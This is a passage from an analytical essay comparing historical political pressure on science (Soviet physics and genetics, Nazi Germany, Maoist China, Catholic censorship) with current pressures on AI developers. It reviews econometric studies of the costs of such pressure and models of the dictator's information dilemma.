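There is only poor evidence that this movement caused Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, after almost six years of Nazi rule. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how Heisenberg, the movement's chief target, became the key figure in the German nuclear project, so quantum theory was not excluded from it. Racial persecution probably did more harm than doctrine. It drove out Lise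 Meitner and Otto Frisch, who went on to explain fission in 1939. The scale of the work was also an obstacle. Even with detailed information from spies, the Soviet Union needed a four-year crash programme and a huge number of prison labourers to build its bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the project.

### The Soviet bomb and the cancelled conference

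After Lysenko's victory in 1948, physics looked like the next target. The quarrel there was mostly between institutions. Physicists at Moscow University resented those in the Academy of Sciences, who held most of the journals, money and privileges, and saw a chance to do to them what Lysenko had done to the geneticists. The party approved a national conference for 21–26 March 1949, and a committee rehearsed it for three months. The draft resolution accused Landau and other leading academicians of servility towards the West, and two physicists of "idealism", a Marxist term of abuse for theories that seem to make reality depend on the mind. The conference did not take place.

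The usual explanation for why physics escaped a purge is that the atomic bomb project needed it. In one version, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, proposed purging relativity and quantum mechanics. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, replied that the bomb depended on both, and Beria told Stalin. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin himself. In Lyons's review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Stalin calls off the conference and tells Beria, "We can always shoot them later." TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* says Stalin "reputedly" made the remark when he stopped Beria from arresting a few scientists. Because the two accounts place the remark in different scenes, it is weak evidence for either.

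Kojevnikov found no document in the party and academy archives to support the story. The party's secretariat made the decision, and he saw no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. He also doubts that Kurchatov could have made such an argument, because officials could not admit, even in private, that true philosophy might harm true physics, and Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb. In April Dmitry Shepilov, the party's head of propaganda, advised postponing the conference because of poor preparation, without proposing a new date. The secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion. Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president and Nikolai's brother, was probably in the room on other business, and Kojevnikov suspects that he had arranged the postponement.

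Kojevnikov criticises Holloway for taking the Kurchatov story at face value. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he had interviewed several of the people who built the bomb, so he knew well what physicists believed, though they may have been repeating a legend. But the lack of a document supporting the story is weak evidence against it, because Stalin could settle matters in conversation. Kojevnikov's account of Vavilov's part is also an inference.

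There is better evidence that the bomb protected the people who worked on it. Vizgin (1999) argues in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* that physicists used the weapons project to fend off ideological attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Kojevnikov himself reports that the speakers who prepared the conference never accused anyone on the bomb project. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, wrote in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books that the authorities spared the Jewish physicists they needed for the bomb during the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last months. But Peierls adds that Stalin and Beria had a list of the project's leaders to arrest if the tests failed. The first test succeeded in August 1949.

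The conference might not have destroyed physics anyway. Its draft resolution would have changed who ran the field but did not ban any theory. Pechenkin (2024) agrees in *Ideological Pressure on Science in the Soviet Union* that the campaigns in physics and chemistry did far less damage to research than Lysenko did in biology. Pendlebury writes in *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science* that physics later stood out as the strongest field of Soviet science. The money that came with the bomb must also have helped.

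### Mathematics, computing and Chinese weapons

Soviet mathematicians mostly worked in peace. In 1936 Pravda attacked Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, partly for publishing his best work abroad, but he kept his place in the Academy. Ideologists later threatened mathematical logic. In 1940 Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of modern probability theory, showed that data a follower of Lysenko had published against Mendel's laws of heredity in fact agreed with them. Kolmogorov could publish this safely at the time, and his career survived, but the leadership did not act on his result and Lysenko's career survived too.

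Cybernetics is the closest of these cases to AI. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded it as a general study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the early 1950s, Soviet writers condemned it as a reactionary pseudoscience. One critic claimed that its supporters wanted to exterminate much of humanity. According to History News Network's *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, he had not read Wiener, and libraries had withdrawn Wiener's book after an earlier attack. Meanwhile, Ekaterina Shkabara and Lev Dashevskii were building the first Soviet computer. Officials expected scientists like them to "criticize and destroy" Western science and also to "overtake and surpass" it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. They managed by building the computer without engaging with the philosophy.

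Scientists rehabilitated cybernetics from 1955, after Stalin's death, and it ended up as a "science in the service of communism", a reversal that Gerovitch traces in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak*. Geneticists and linguists could even use its name for protection, according to blu3mo's notes on the book. The earlier condemnation still did damage, which is easy to overlook because the first Soviet computers worked. Gerovitch judged that the bad image of cybernetics "did seriously narrow down" the range of uses for those computers, in a passage quoted in another reader's notes on the book.

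China's weapons scientists faced a more violent threat in the Cultural Revolution, the campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1966 against supposed enemies in the party and among educated people. Radicals denounced relativity as bourgeois, and universities stopped admitting students. China still tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970. But the bomb's designers had made their main breakthrough before the turmoil began, so the test does not show that the programme escaped harm. The premier, Zhou Enlai, put leading weapons scientists under protection, but in June 1968 a mob from a rival faction still beat to death Yao Tongbin, a specialist in rocket materials. Geneticists, who had regained official approval in 1956, lost it again and suffered along with most other scientists.

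### Why some fields survived

Four explanations suggest themselves. Officials may leave a field alone because its results are hard to fake, because the military needs it, because it has a powerful patron, or because scientists can satisfy the doctrine without changing their technical work. The cases compare as follows:

| Field | Results hard to fake? | Military need | Patron | Doctrine separable from the work? | Outcome |
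|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Partly, and slowly | Low | Stalin, on Lysenko's side | No | Banned from 1948, restored in the 1960s |
| Soviet linguistics | No | Low | Stalin | Partly | Conventional theory won |
| Soviet physics | Yes | High | Sergei Vavilov, perhaps Shepilov | Yes | Little damage after 1945 |
| German theoretical physics | Yes | High in wartime | Himmler, from 1938 | Yes | Theories survived, many people lost |
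| Soviet computing | Yes | High | Not clear | Mostly | Machines built, uses narrowed |
| Chinese weapons science | Yes | High | Zhou Enlai | Yes | Bomb built, some scientists persecuted |

Results that are hard to fake do most to protect a science from political doctrine when they come quickly and leave little room for excuses. If a bomb fails to explode, no report can hide it. A bad harvest is also visible, but it takes a year to arrive and has many possible causes, which gave Lysenko time to blame saboteurs and make new promises. Stalin had received reports of Lysenko's failures by the early 1950s and still left him in his post. Linguistics, however, survived even though nobody could test it by experiment.

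Military need explains much of the kinder treatment of physics. But the state needed food at least as badly as weapons, and that need made Lysenko stronger, perhaps because desperate rulers listen to whoever promises the most. Military value also did not protect everyone before the war, when the purges took many of the most promising scientists in every field.

Protection by a powerful patron could explain almost every case in the table, but that is partly a weakness of the explanation, because historians can usually find a powerful friend of the winning side afterwards. Eastern Europe gives a fairer test. East German biologists lived under the same official ideology as Soviet ones, yet almost none tried to support Lysenko's theory, while Romania kept it until the mid-1960s. The requirement to reject genes evidently came from Stalin's choices rather than from Marxism. Two years after he ruined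 genetics, Stalin rescued conventional linguistics. Patronage is powerful but unreliable protection, because it depends on what one person happens to believe.

Another explanation, from Peierls, is that physics had brave leaders and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. The leaders' courage may well have mattered, but Kojevnikov's archival evidence shows that physics had plenty of ambitious accusers in 1949, who failed to get the conference they wanted.

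The accusers' demands depended on how easily a science's technical content could be separated from its philosophical interpretation. Sergei Vavilov, following Lenin, insisted that the technical problems of physics belonged to experts and only their interpretation to philosophers. Stalin drew a similar line when he wrote about linguistics. Physicists could therefore give up a suspect word such as "annihilation" and keep the equations, much as Heisenberg could keep relativity if he left out Einstein's name. Geneticists could not make a similar concession, because denying that genes exist would have left them without a subject. Separability was a good defence, but someone in power had to accept it, and the line between science and philosophy could be moved. A gene is a material thing, so a better-connected defender might have presented it as a triumph of materialism.

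### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

AI is much closer to physics than to genetics in one respect, which is that its science can be separated from political doctrine. Neither China's Interim Measures nor the American purchasing order favours one theory of machine learning over another. No engineer in either country has to deny that neural networks work, the way Soviet biologists had to deny that genes existed.

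In another sense, it holds less well for AI than it did for physics. A physicist could delete a politically objectionable word without changing the equation. But a language model uses the same weights for mathematics and politics, so tuning its politics may also affect its other abilities. No earlier technology had this problem, so we cannot determine from history how much damage it does.

AI results are hard to fake in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the code or check the proof. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it on such tasks, so a regime would soon find out if political training had ruined its models' mathematics. There is no comparable check on a model's account of Chinese politics, which could get steadily worse while the model kept passing the government's tests.

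Military need clearly applies to AI too, since governments on both sides of the Pacific want it for their armed forces. China's exemption for non-public systems also gives researchers some of the protection that the bomb gave Kurchatov's staff. But the exemption covers only certain kinds of work, and it helps a company less if its income depends on a public chatbot.

Chinese AI companies have influence over regulation for now. Regulators softened the 2023 draft rules, and leading developers helped write the security standard. But a ruler's support is the least dependable of the four conditions, and an enthusiastic ruler can do as much harm as a hostile one. Stalin backed Lysenko because he wanted more food and believed Lysenko's promise to deliver it soonest. A leader could make the same mistake with a developer who promised a highly capable and perfectly loyal model, especially if engineers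 who knew better were afraid to object.

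## How much does political pressure on researchers and AI developers cost?

The history of Soviet genetics doesn't provide a precise estimate of the harm. Economists have looked for cases where a government's action affected some researchers but not similar ones. They can then estimate the loss by comparing the two groups.

Governments can remove researchers, cut them off from other people's work, or make them profess an official doctrine. Most of the good estimates are for removal and isolation. Making researchers profess a doctrine is closer to what people usually mean by political obedience, but its effects are much harder to measure, partly because researchers who only pretend to agree have good reason to hide it.

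### Losing people

The Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities in 1933, and bombs later destroyed some university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists or buildings, while others lost none. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these differences to compare how the two kinds of loss affected research. A department that lost 10 per cent of its scientific talent produced 0.2 standard deviations less research (a standard deviation measures how widely output normally varies). Losing the same share of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

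Losing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists. Their absence apparently did not make the colleagues who stayed less productive. *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger's earlier study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, found no evidence that the number or quality of a scientist's local colleagues affected that scientist's output. The lasting damage therefore came mainly from losing the scientists who left and failing to attract good recruits afterwards.

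The main weakness is that every department in the comparison was under Nazi rule, so the estimate leaves out any harm the regime did to all of them alike, by frightening everyone or wasting students' time. The result may also apply less well to modern science. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Waldinger noted that research now relies much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. AI is an extreme case, since even the best researchers can't train a leading model without a huge amount of computing power.

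### Losing access to information

The First World War split scientists into hostile camps that stopped sharing their work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less of the research that earned Nobel nominations. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research lost twice as much productivity as those who had depended on the top 3 per cent. War caused this isolation, not censorship, but the findings suggest that isolation does the most harm to people working near the frontier of research.

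Google held about 40 per cent of mainland China's search market at the end of 2009. In January 2010, after a major cyberattack, it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese results, and by the end of June mainland users could hardly reach its search engine. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, found that after Google's exit, mainland economists' published output fell by about 28 per cent and their citations by about 30 per cent, relative to economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

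The pattern of losses supports the explanation. Economists with foreign co-authors, who could learn about new work from them, published only 20 per cent less. The quarter of economists with the most citations per paper published 39.5 per cent less, so the people nearest the frontier again lost the most.

Still, 28 per cent is a surprisingly large effect for one search engine, since Baidu and the journals' own websites remained available. The estimate assumes that economists on the mainland would otherwise have followed the same path as those in Taiwan and Hong Kong, a strong assumption given how fast China's university system was changing. Hussinger and Palladini studied only economics, which they chose because it needs no laboratories. Fields that depend on equipment may lose proportionally less when information becomes harder to find.

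In *Shadow of the great firewall*, a study of inventors, Zheng and Wang (2020) found a smaller loss. After China blocked all of Google's remaining services on 1 June 2014, the economic value of inventions from China dropped by about 8 per cent, or $57,000, compared with inventions from nearby places. According to their own summary, Zheng and Wang used American patents and compared Chinese inventors with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who had similar patents. After the block, Chinese inventors drew less on ideas from outside their usual fields. Inventors with many collaborators suffered less, and those in fields close to basic science suffered more.

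Zheng and Wang date China's loss of Google to 2014, while Hussinger and Palladini argue that the search engine had effectively gone four years earlier. If Hussinger and Palladini are right, the inventors had already lost most of their access by the end of Zheng and Wang's "before" period, so the 8 per cent would understate the full effect. The 8 per cent could also reflect something else that happened in China around 2014. Inventors who file in the United States are also unusual, since most probably have foreign contacts and read English.

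The government blocked the search engine to control political information, and economists and engineers lost a research tool as a side effect. AI developers face the same risk, though a company collecting pretraining text has more ways around such a block than a single economist does.

### Steering researchers towards safe subjects

Censorship can also change what people choose to work on. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, studied this over three and a half centuries. They listed scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked whose books the Catholic Church had banned. The first Roman index of forbidden books appeared in 1559. Italian scholars had been among the most productive in Europe, but their output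 then fell far behind:

| Period | Median publications per scholar, Italy | Median publications per scholar, Great Britain and Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 |

This decline has many possible causes, including the shift of trade to the Atlantic, wars and plague. To isolate the effect of censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model. In the model, authors learn from the previous generation's books and keep the best idea they find. Printers choose between books that comply with Church teaching and "revolutionary" ones. When the Church bans some of the revolutionary books, the next generation has fewer good ones to learn from, so its revolutionary work is worse. Printers then turn to compliant books, and the process repeats.

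Small bans can therefore have large effects over time. In the model, banning 18 per cent of non-conformist books cut the share of non-conformist authors from 52 per cent around 1500 to 29 per cent two centuries later. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher. About half of the loss came from talent moving to compliant subjects and half from the missing books. Italy's falling incomes did about a quarter as much damage as censorship.

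The 43 per cent refers to logarithms, so the claimed loss is much larger than it sounds. The median Italian scholar in the last period had 27 publications, and the natural logarithm of 27 is about 3.3. Raising that by 43 per cent gives 4.7, which corresponds to about 110 publications.

The estimate is also less certain than a direct comparison would be, because nobody can observe an uncensored Italy and the figure depends on the model's assumptions about how ideas spread. Blasutto and de la Croix's measure of output is also flawed. It counts every edition of a work, including those printed after the author's death, so a ban lowers measured output even if it has no effect on anyone's thinking.

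The result is still relevant to AI because it describes harm that builds up through career choices over generations, which a test of a finished model would miss. But the Church had banned ideas central to the new science, including the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, whereas the forbidden subjects in China are mostly political. An ambitious young researcher who avoids them can work on mathematics or programming instead, and that shift in talent could even make AI more capable.

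Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Political Pressure and the Direction of Research*, came closer to measuring conformity among living scientists. They collected the publications of researchers at 109 leading Chinese universities and used software to compare the research topics of staff with those of their leaders. Staff began to move towards a new leader's topics immediately after the leader took office, and not before, so the leader probably caused the change. This influence is partly political in China, because the state appoints deans and heads of department centrally. However, adopting a leader's research topic is very different from professing a doctrine, and academics in free countries also choose topics to suit whoever controls their funding.

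### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure all of these pressures together. It matches an index of academic freedom, based on ratings by more than 2,000 experts, with patent records for 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. It compares each country with itself at other times, after allowing for changes that affected every country in a given year. A rise of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later and 29 per cent more citations to a country's patents five years later. One standard deviation is a big change, about a third of the distance between the least free and the freest cases.

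The effect on patents shrinks to about 32 per cent in a smaller sample where Audretsch and colleagues could also adjust for income, population and migration. The effect on citations shrinks to about 15 per cent in the years after 1980. They also tried to establish cause and effect by using a country's past level of democracy to predict its academic freedom. This works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom, and they concede that other research casts doubt on this. With these and similar methods, the estimates for citations run from 54 to 216 per cent, a range too wide to be of much use.

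The data have problems too. Experts had to rate conditions as far back as 1900, and they may rate a country as less free because they know it did badly. Patents filed in a country need not come from inventors there, so a freer country might just attract more foreign applicants. Countries also seldom restrict universities without doing much else at the same time, as when Germany's academic freedom collapsed before the Second World War, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the restrictions.

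China is an exception to the study's average result. Its index score in 2021 was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it is one of the world's largest sources of patent applications. The average across 157 countries may still be correct, but it may be a poor guide to the progress of Chinese AI. Between 2011 and 2021, the index fell slightly more in the United States (by 0.15) than in China (by 0.12), though from a far higher level.

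Audretsch and colleagues offer a reason why AI companies may depend less on this kind of freedom. Early research is so uncertain that scientists do best when they can follow their own ideas, but turning an invention into a product benefits from direction by managers. Building a language model involves a lot of product development. A country with timid academics could do well at it for some time, particularly while researchers elsewhere keep publishing new ideas.

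### When the state is a customer

Governments can also help developers by buying from them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, which police use to identify protesters and track suspects. They combined records of local unrest, government contracts and the software each company registered with the authorities.

Police in places with unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. The technology also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, so Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police had already bought the technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in past purchases reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter. AI that other local agencies had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably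 doesn't just reflect well-run local governments.

They then followed companies before and after their first police contract from a place with above-average recent unrest. Over the next two years, each company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts, and companies without contracts showed no sign of losing out.

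Any government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues also compared police contracts with contracts from other agencies in the same troubled places. The police contracts still led to about 10 more products. When they adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. When they used the weather to predict unrest instead of counting actual events, the adjusted difference was again about four, but it was significant. Beraja and colleagues argue that adjusting for contract value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. The benefit is probably real, but it could easily be half the headline figure.

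Data may explain much of it. Police cameras record enormous numbers of faces, and a company that trains its software on them can use what it has learned in products for shops or banks. Winners of police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than winners of other contracts, although exporting was very rare in this industry. Beraja and colleagues count products, which is a weak measure of quality, and they describe most of the products as small inventions. They also say they do not think China's success in AI comes mainly from repression.

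There are good reasons to doubt that the same would happen with language models. Facial-recognition software produces no political content, and the police and a bank both want it to match faces accurately, so political demand rewards greater capability. But a government that wants an obedient chatbot wants it to withhold or distort some answers, which may make it less capable. The state also gave facial-recognition companies footage that nobody else had, whereas its best-known effect on Chinese text has been to delete some of it.

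The police contracts studied in *AI-tocracy* gave the companies more resources and placed no restrictions on them, so the paper does not measure how much political pressure reduces capability. But it is evidence against the broader claim that autocracy and advanced AI cannot coexist. A regime could give its language-model developers enough money, data and customers to make up for any capability they lose to its restrictions.

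### Pressure on AI developers

None of these studies covers the companies that build today's leading language models. Governments have put several kinds of political pressure on those companies, but most of this pressure is far better documented than any harm it caused.

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, shortly after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Over the next two years, the government fined Alibaba and several other technology companies and tightened its control of the industry. Beraja and colleagues cite Ma's treatment as a sign that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are at the mercy of the state. But their method cannot measure the damage the crackdown did, because it removes the effects of anything that affected all companies in the same quarter. A good estimate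 would need to compare the affected companies with similar Chinese AI companies that the crackdown spared, and to separate the crackdown's effects from those of the pandemic and the American restrictions on chips that began in October 2022.

The crackdown does not appear to have driven large numbers of AI researchers out of China. MacroPolo, an American research group, used papers at a leading AI conference to track where top researchers worked. Between 2019 and 2022, the years of the crackdown, China's share rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while America's fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Conference papers are an imperfect measure of talent, and China's share might have risen faster without the crackdown, but a mass departure would probably have shown up in these figures.

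DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese laboratory can do with people trained in China. In 2025, researchers at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. The company therefore depends less on persuading emigrants to return. In Germany, by contrast, the dismissal of star scientists kept other good people away.

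Some of this loyalty may not be voluntary. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. These restrictions could help or harm research, and the reports don't establish which. Travel limits prevent the loss of people, which was the most damaging loss in Waldinger's study. But they also reduce contact with foreign colleagues, and such contact seems to have protected Chinese economists and inventors when they lost access to Google. The harm may be modest at first because papers, code and open-weight models still cross borders, but it could grow if ambitious students come to see a job at a leading laboratory as a trap.

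Many programmers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, to escape the war, the draft or the economic consequences of sanctions. A government minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left by the end of that year. The researcher Johannes Wachs checked the locations that active developers gave on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent of those who had been in Russia listed a new country, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers from similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

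This evidence measures the loss of people well, with a sensible comparison group, but it does not measure what happened to Russian AI. Sanctions also cut off Russian companies' supply of advanced chips, so weak Russian models would not prove that emigration was to blame. Waldinger's result gives some reason to expect lasting harm, because the departures were concentrated among the most productive people. Many of the emigrants were fleeing a war, so their departure does not show what a demand for political conformity would do by itself.

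American pressure has mostly been threats to business. Besides the purchasing order of July 2025, the government had a public dispute in early 2026 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The company went to court. The dispute was about what customers could do with a model, and the penalty did not change the model's weights, so testing Claude before and after would not reveal a loss of capability. Any loss would come through lower revenue or through engineers who decide to work somewhere else.

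## Why do rulers who punish dissent end up misinformed?

Political pressure can also leave a government knowing less about its own country, which studies of researchers or companies would not detect. People who fear punishment tell the ruler what he wants to hear, so the more he punishes unwelcome speech, the less he learns about the public and his own officials, a problem known as the dictator's information dilemma.

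### Applause and its meaning

The economist Ronald Wintrobe, who named this problem, illustrates it in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998) with the Roman emperor Nero. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize, and Greek envoys begged him to sing after dinner. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. A ruler who commands applause can't use it to find out whether he plays well. Wintrobe argues that power makes rulers insecure, because frightened subjects hide their opinions and the ruler can't tell who would desert him.

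Timur Kuran, another economist, argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who dislike their government hide their opinion in public as long as the opposition looks weak, because stating it is dangerous. He calls this preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then collapse after a trivial event.

In a hypothetical group of ten citizens, everyone privately wants the government gone. One will protest whatever happens. Two others will each join once they see two people protesting, a fourth needs to see three, a fifth four, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person protests, because nobody else sees enough protesters to join. If one of the two who were waiting for two protesters has a bad week and decides that one is enough, she joins, which brings in the third person, then the fourth, and soon all ten are protesting. Before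 that week, both the ruler and the citizens saw what looked like one malcontent and nine loyal subjects. Better spies would help the ruler only up to a point, since people may not know what they would do in a crowd until they are in one.

Romania's Communist leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, is the standard example. In December 1989, four days before his execution, he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in the Bucharest square where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. This time people jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock.

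### How fear ruins a report

A ruler also depends on reports from his own officials, and fear can destroy much of the information in them. Suppose a province's harvest fails in 30 years out of 100, and officials never invent a failure. If they feel safe, they report 90 per cent of failures. Over a century they report 27 failures and write "all is well" in the other 73 years, 3 of which were failures. The chance that an "all is well" report is false is therefore 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent.

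Then the ruler starts punishing officials for bad harvests, and they admit only 20 per cent of failures. They report 6 and write "all is well" in 94 years, 24 of which were failures. The same words now leave a chance of 24 in 94, or about 26 per cent. In general, if f is the share of years in which the harvest fails and a is the share of failures that officials admit, then

P(failure, given "all is well") = f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + (1 − f)]

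Without a report, the ruler would put the chance of failure at 30 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from the frightened officials' reassurance. A shrewd ruler can do this calculation and discount what he reads, but he still can't tell which of the 94 years are bad.

Suppose that sending emergency grain costs the ruler 1 unit and prevents all the harm, while a failure without relief loses him 5 units. With candid officials, he sends grain only when they report a failure. Over a century he spends 27 units on relief and loses 15 in the three failures he misses, a total of 42. With frightened officials, his cheapest policy is to send grain every year, which costs 100. He would do the same without any reports, so their reports are worth nothing to him.

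*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to revolts. In its model, a ruler is popular with probability p. If he is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, it still shows support with probability q, which rises as the regime becomes more repressive. When the public shows support, he should put the chance that he is popular at p / [p + (1 − p)q]. If p is 40 per cent, seeing support raises his estimate to 87 per cent when q is 10 per cent, but only to 43 per cent when q is 90 per cent.

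The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. Repression makes the public's behaviour a less reliable sign of its opinion, but it also makes mobilising cheaper, because he already pays the police. When the public openly shows discontent, the ruler always mobilises. When it shows support in a mild regime, both sides believe it, so the opposition doesn't challenge him. In a very repressive regime, neither side believes it, and the ruler always mobilises, often unnecessarily. In between, if he was unlikely to be popular to begin with, he gambles that the support is real and sometimes loses power, as Ceauşescu did.

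In the model, the most repressive ruler survives, but his ignorance makes him waste effort, like the ruler who sends grain every year. Because he survives, the model doesn't support Wintrobe's further conclusion that a stronger dictator has more reason to be afraid. The model's result depends on the assumption that the ruler and the opposition see the same signal. A ruler with good private intelligence would do better.

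### Why some dictators allow freer media

A ruler whose officials hide bad news out of fear might let newspapers report it. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, 2009) models when he would. In the model, the ruler decides how free the media will be, and his bureaucrats decide how hard to work. Free media expose poor work, which lets the ruler reward and punish the right people, so bureaucrats try harder. But citizens read the same newspapers, and if they learn that the government is failing, they may coordinate a revolt.

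Whether a ruler allows a free press depends on where his income comes from. If he lives off taxes on a productive economy, he needs competent administration and may accept the risk of a free press to get it. Oil brings in money even when the bureaucracy is incompetent, so an oil-rich ruler gains less from a free press. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin compared countries over time and found that media were less free where oil was more plentiful, especially in non-democracies. This fits the theory, but oil money also makes it easier to buy newspapers, which would produce the same pattern even if rulers didn't care how well the bureaucracy worked.

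The key assumption is that the ruler has no private source of information as good as a free press. He could send a secret service to watch the bureaucrats, but its agents might take bribes from the people they watch, so he would also need someone to watch the agents.

### Loyal advisers or able ones

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why a ruler may not want to solve this problem by appointing clever people who can work out the truth for themselves. In the paper, a dictator chooses how competent a chief minister, or vizier, to hire. An enemy may try to recruit the vizier into a plot, and the vizier decides whether to betray the dictator. Competence here means being good at judging situations, including how likely a plot is to succeed.

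Suppose one in five plots against a dictator would succeed, and the dictator executes anyone who joins a failed one. A mediocre vizier can't tell which plots will succeed, so joining one means an 80 per cent chance of death, and he stays loyal. An able vizier recognises the plot that will succeed and joins it. The dictator can't easily secure his loyalty with rewards or threats, because the vizier can't be sure the dictator will keep his promises, and the dictator can only punish him if the plot fails. Because of this loyalty-competence tradeoff, weak and insecure dictators choose mediocre subordinates.

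The result depends on the assumption that the same skill makes a subordinate both useful and dangerous. This is plausible for generals, police chiefs and close advisers, but much less so for engineers, since knowing how to train a language model does not help anyone judge whether a coup would succeed. The tradeoff should therefore harm the people who interpret information for a ruler more than the people who build his technology.

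Egorov and Sonin's later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, adds a feedback loop. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore cares more about loyalty and less about competence, and makes worse decisions. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, where better-informed subordinates had no chance of stopping the plan. Such famous disasters are easy to find, though, so they are weak evidence for the model, and democracies have also invaded countries on bad information.

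### False harvests in the Great Leap Forward

Some regimes have punished people for reporting accurate information. The Soviet census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than Stalin's government had led the public to expect, partly because so many had died in the famine of 1932–33. The government suppressed the results and executed the officials in charge. A new census two years later reported about 170 million.

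The deadliest case is China's Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise the country within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. Officials competed to announce record harvests. One county in Guangxi claimed 65 tonnes of rice from a single mu (about 670 square metres), several hundred times an ordinary crop. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, then cut the figure to 250 million the following year. Later official statistics put it at about 200 million.

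The state decided how much grain to take from the countryside partly on the basis of these claims. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took some 67 million, more than the year before. Officials who had boasted of a huge crop could not easily say that the granaries were empty. Most estimates of the famine's death toll range from 15 to 45 million.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that food production in 1959 was still almost three times what the population needed to survive, and that regions producing more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the normal pattern. They argue that the government fixed its demands in advance and couldn't easily learn about the bad harvest or respond to it. Places that usually grew the most had to hand over the most, even when their crop had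 failed. This inflexible system would have caused trouble even without deliberate lies, so the false reports can't account for the whole famine.

Mao also knew more than the story of false reports suggests. In February 1959 he circulated a report from Guangdong that villages were hiding grain. Many of them were, but the report made it easier for officials to treat genuine hunger as a trick. The harvest calculation assumes that nobody reports a false failure. Once a ruler suspects that some people do, he has reason to doubt true reports of failure as well. In April Mao urged local cadres to tell the truth about yields and admitted that pressure from above had produced many of the lies. That summer his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a private letter with accurate criticism of the campaign. Mao dismissed him for it and began a purge of "right opportunists", and officials went back to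 seizing grain.

### Growth seen from space

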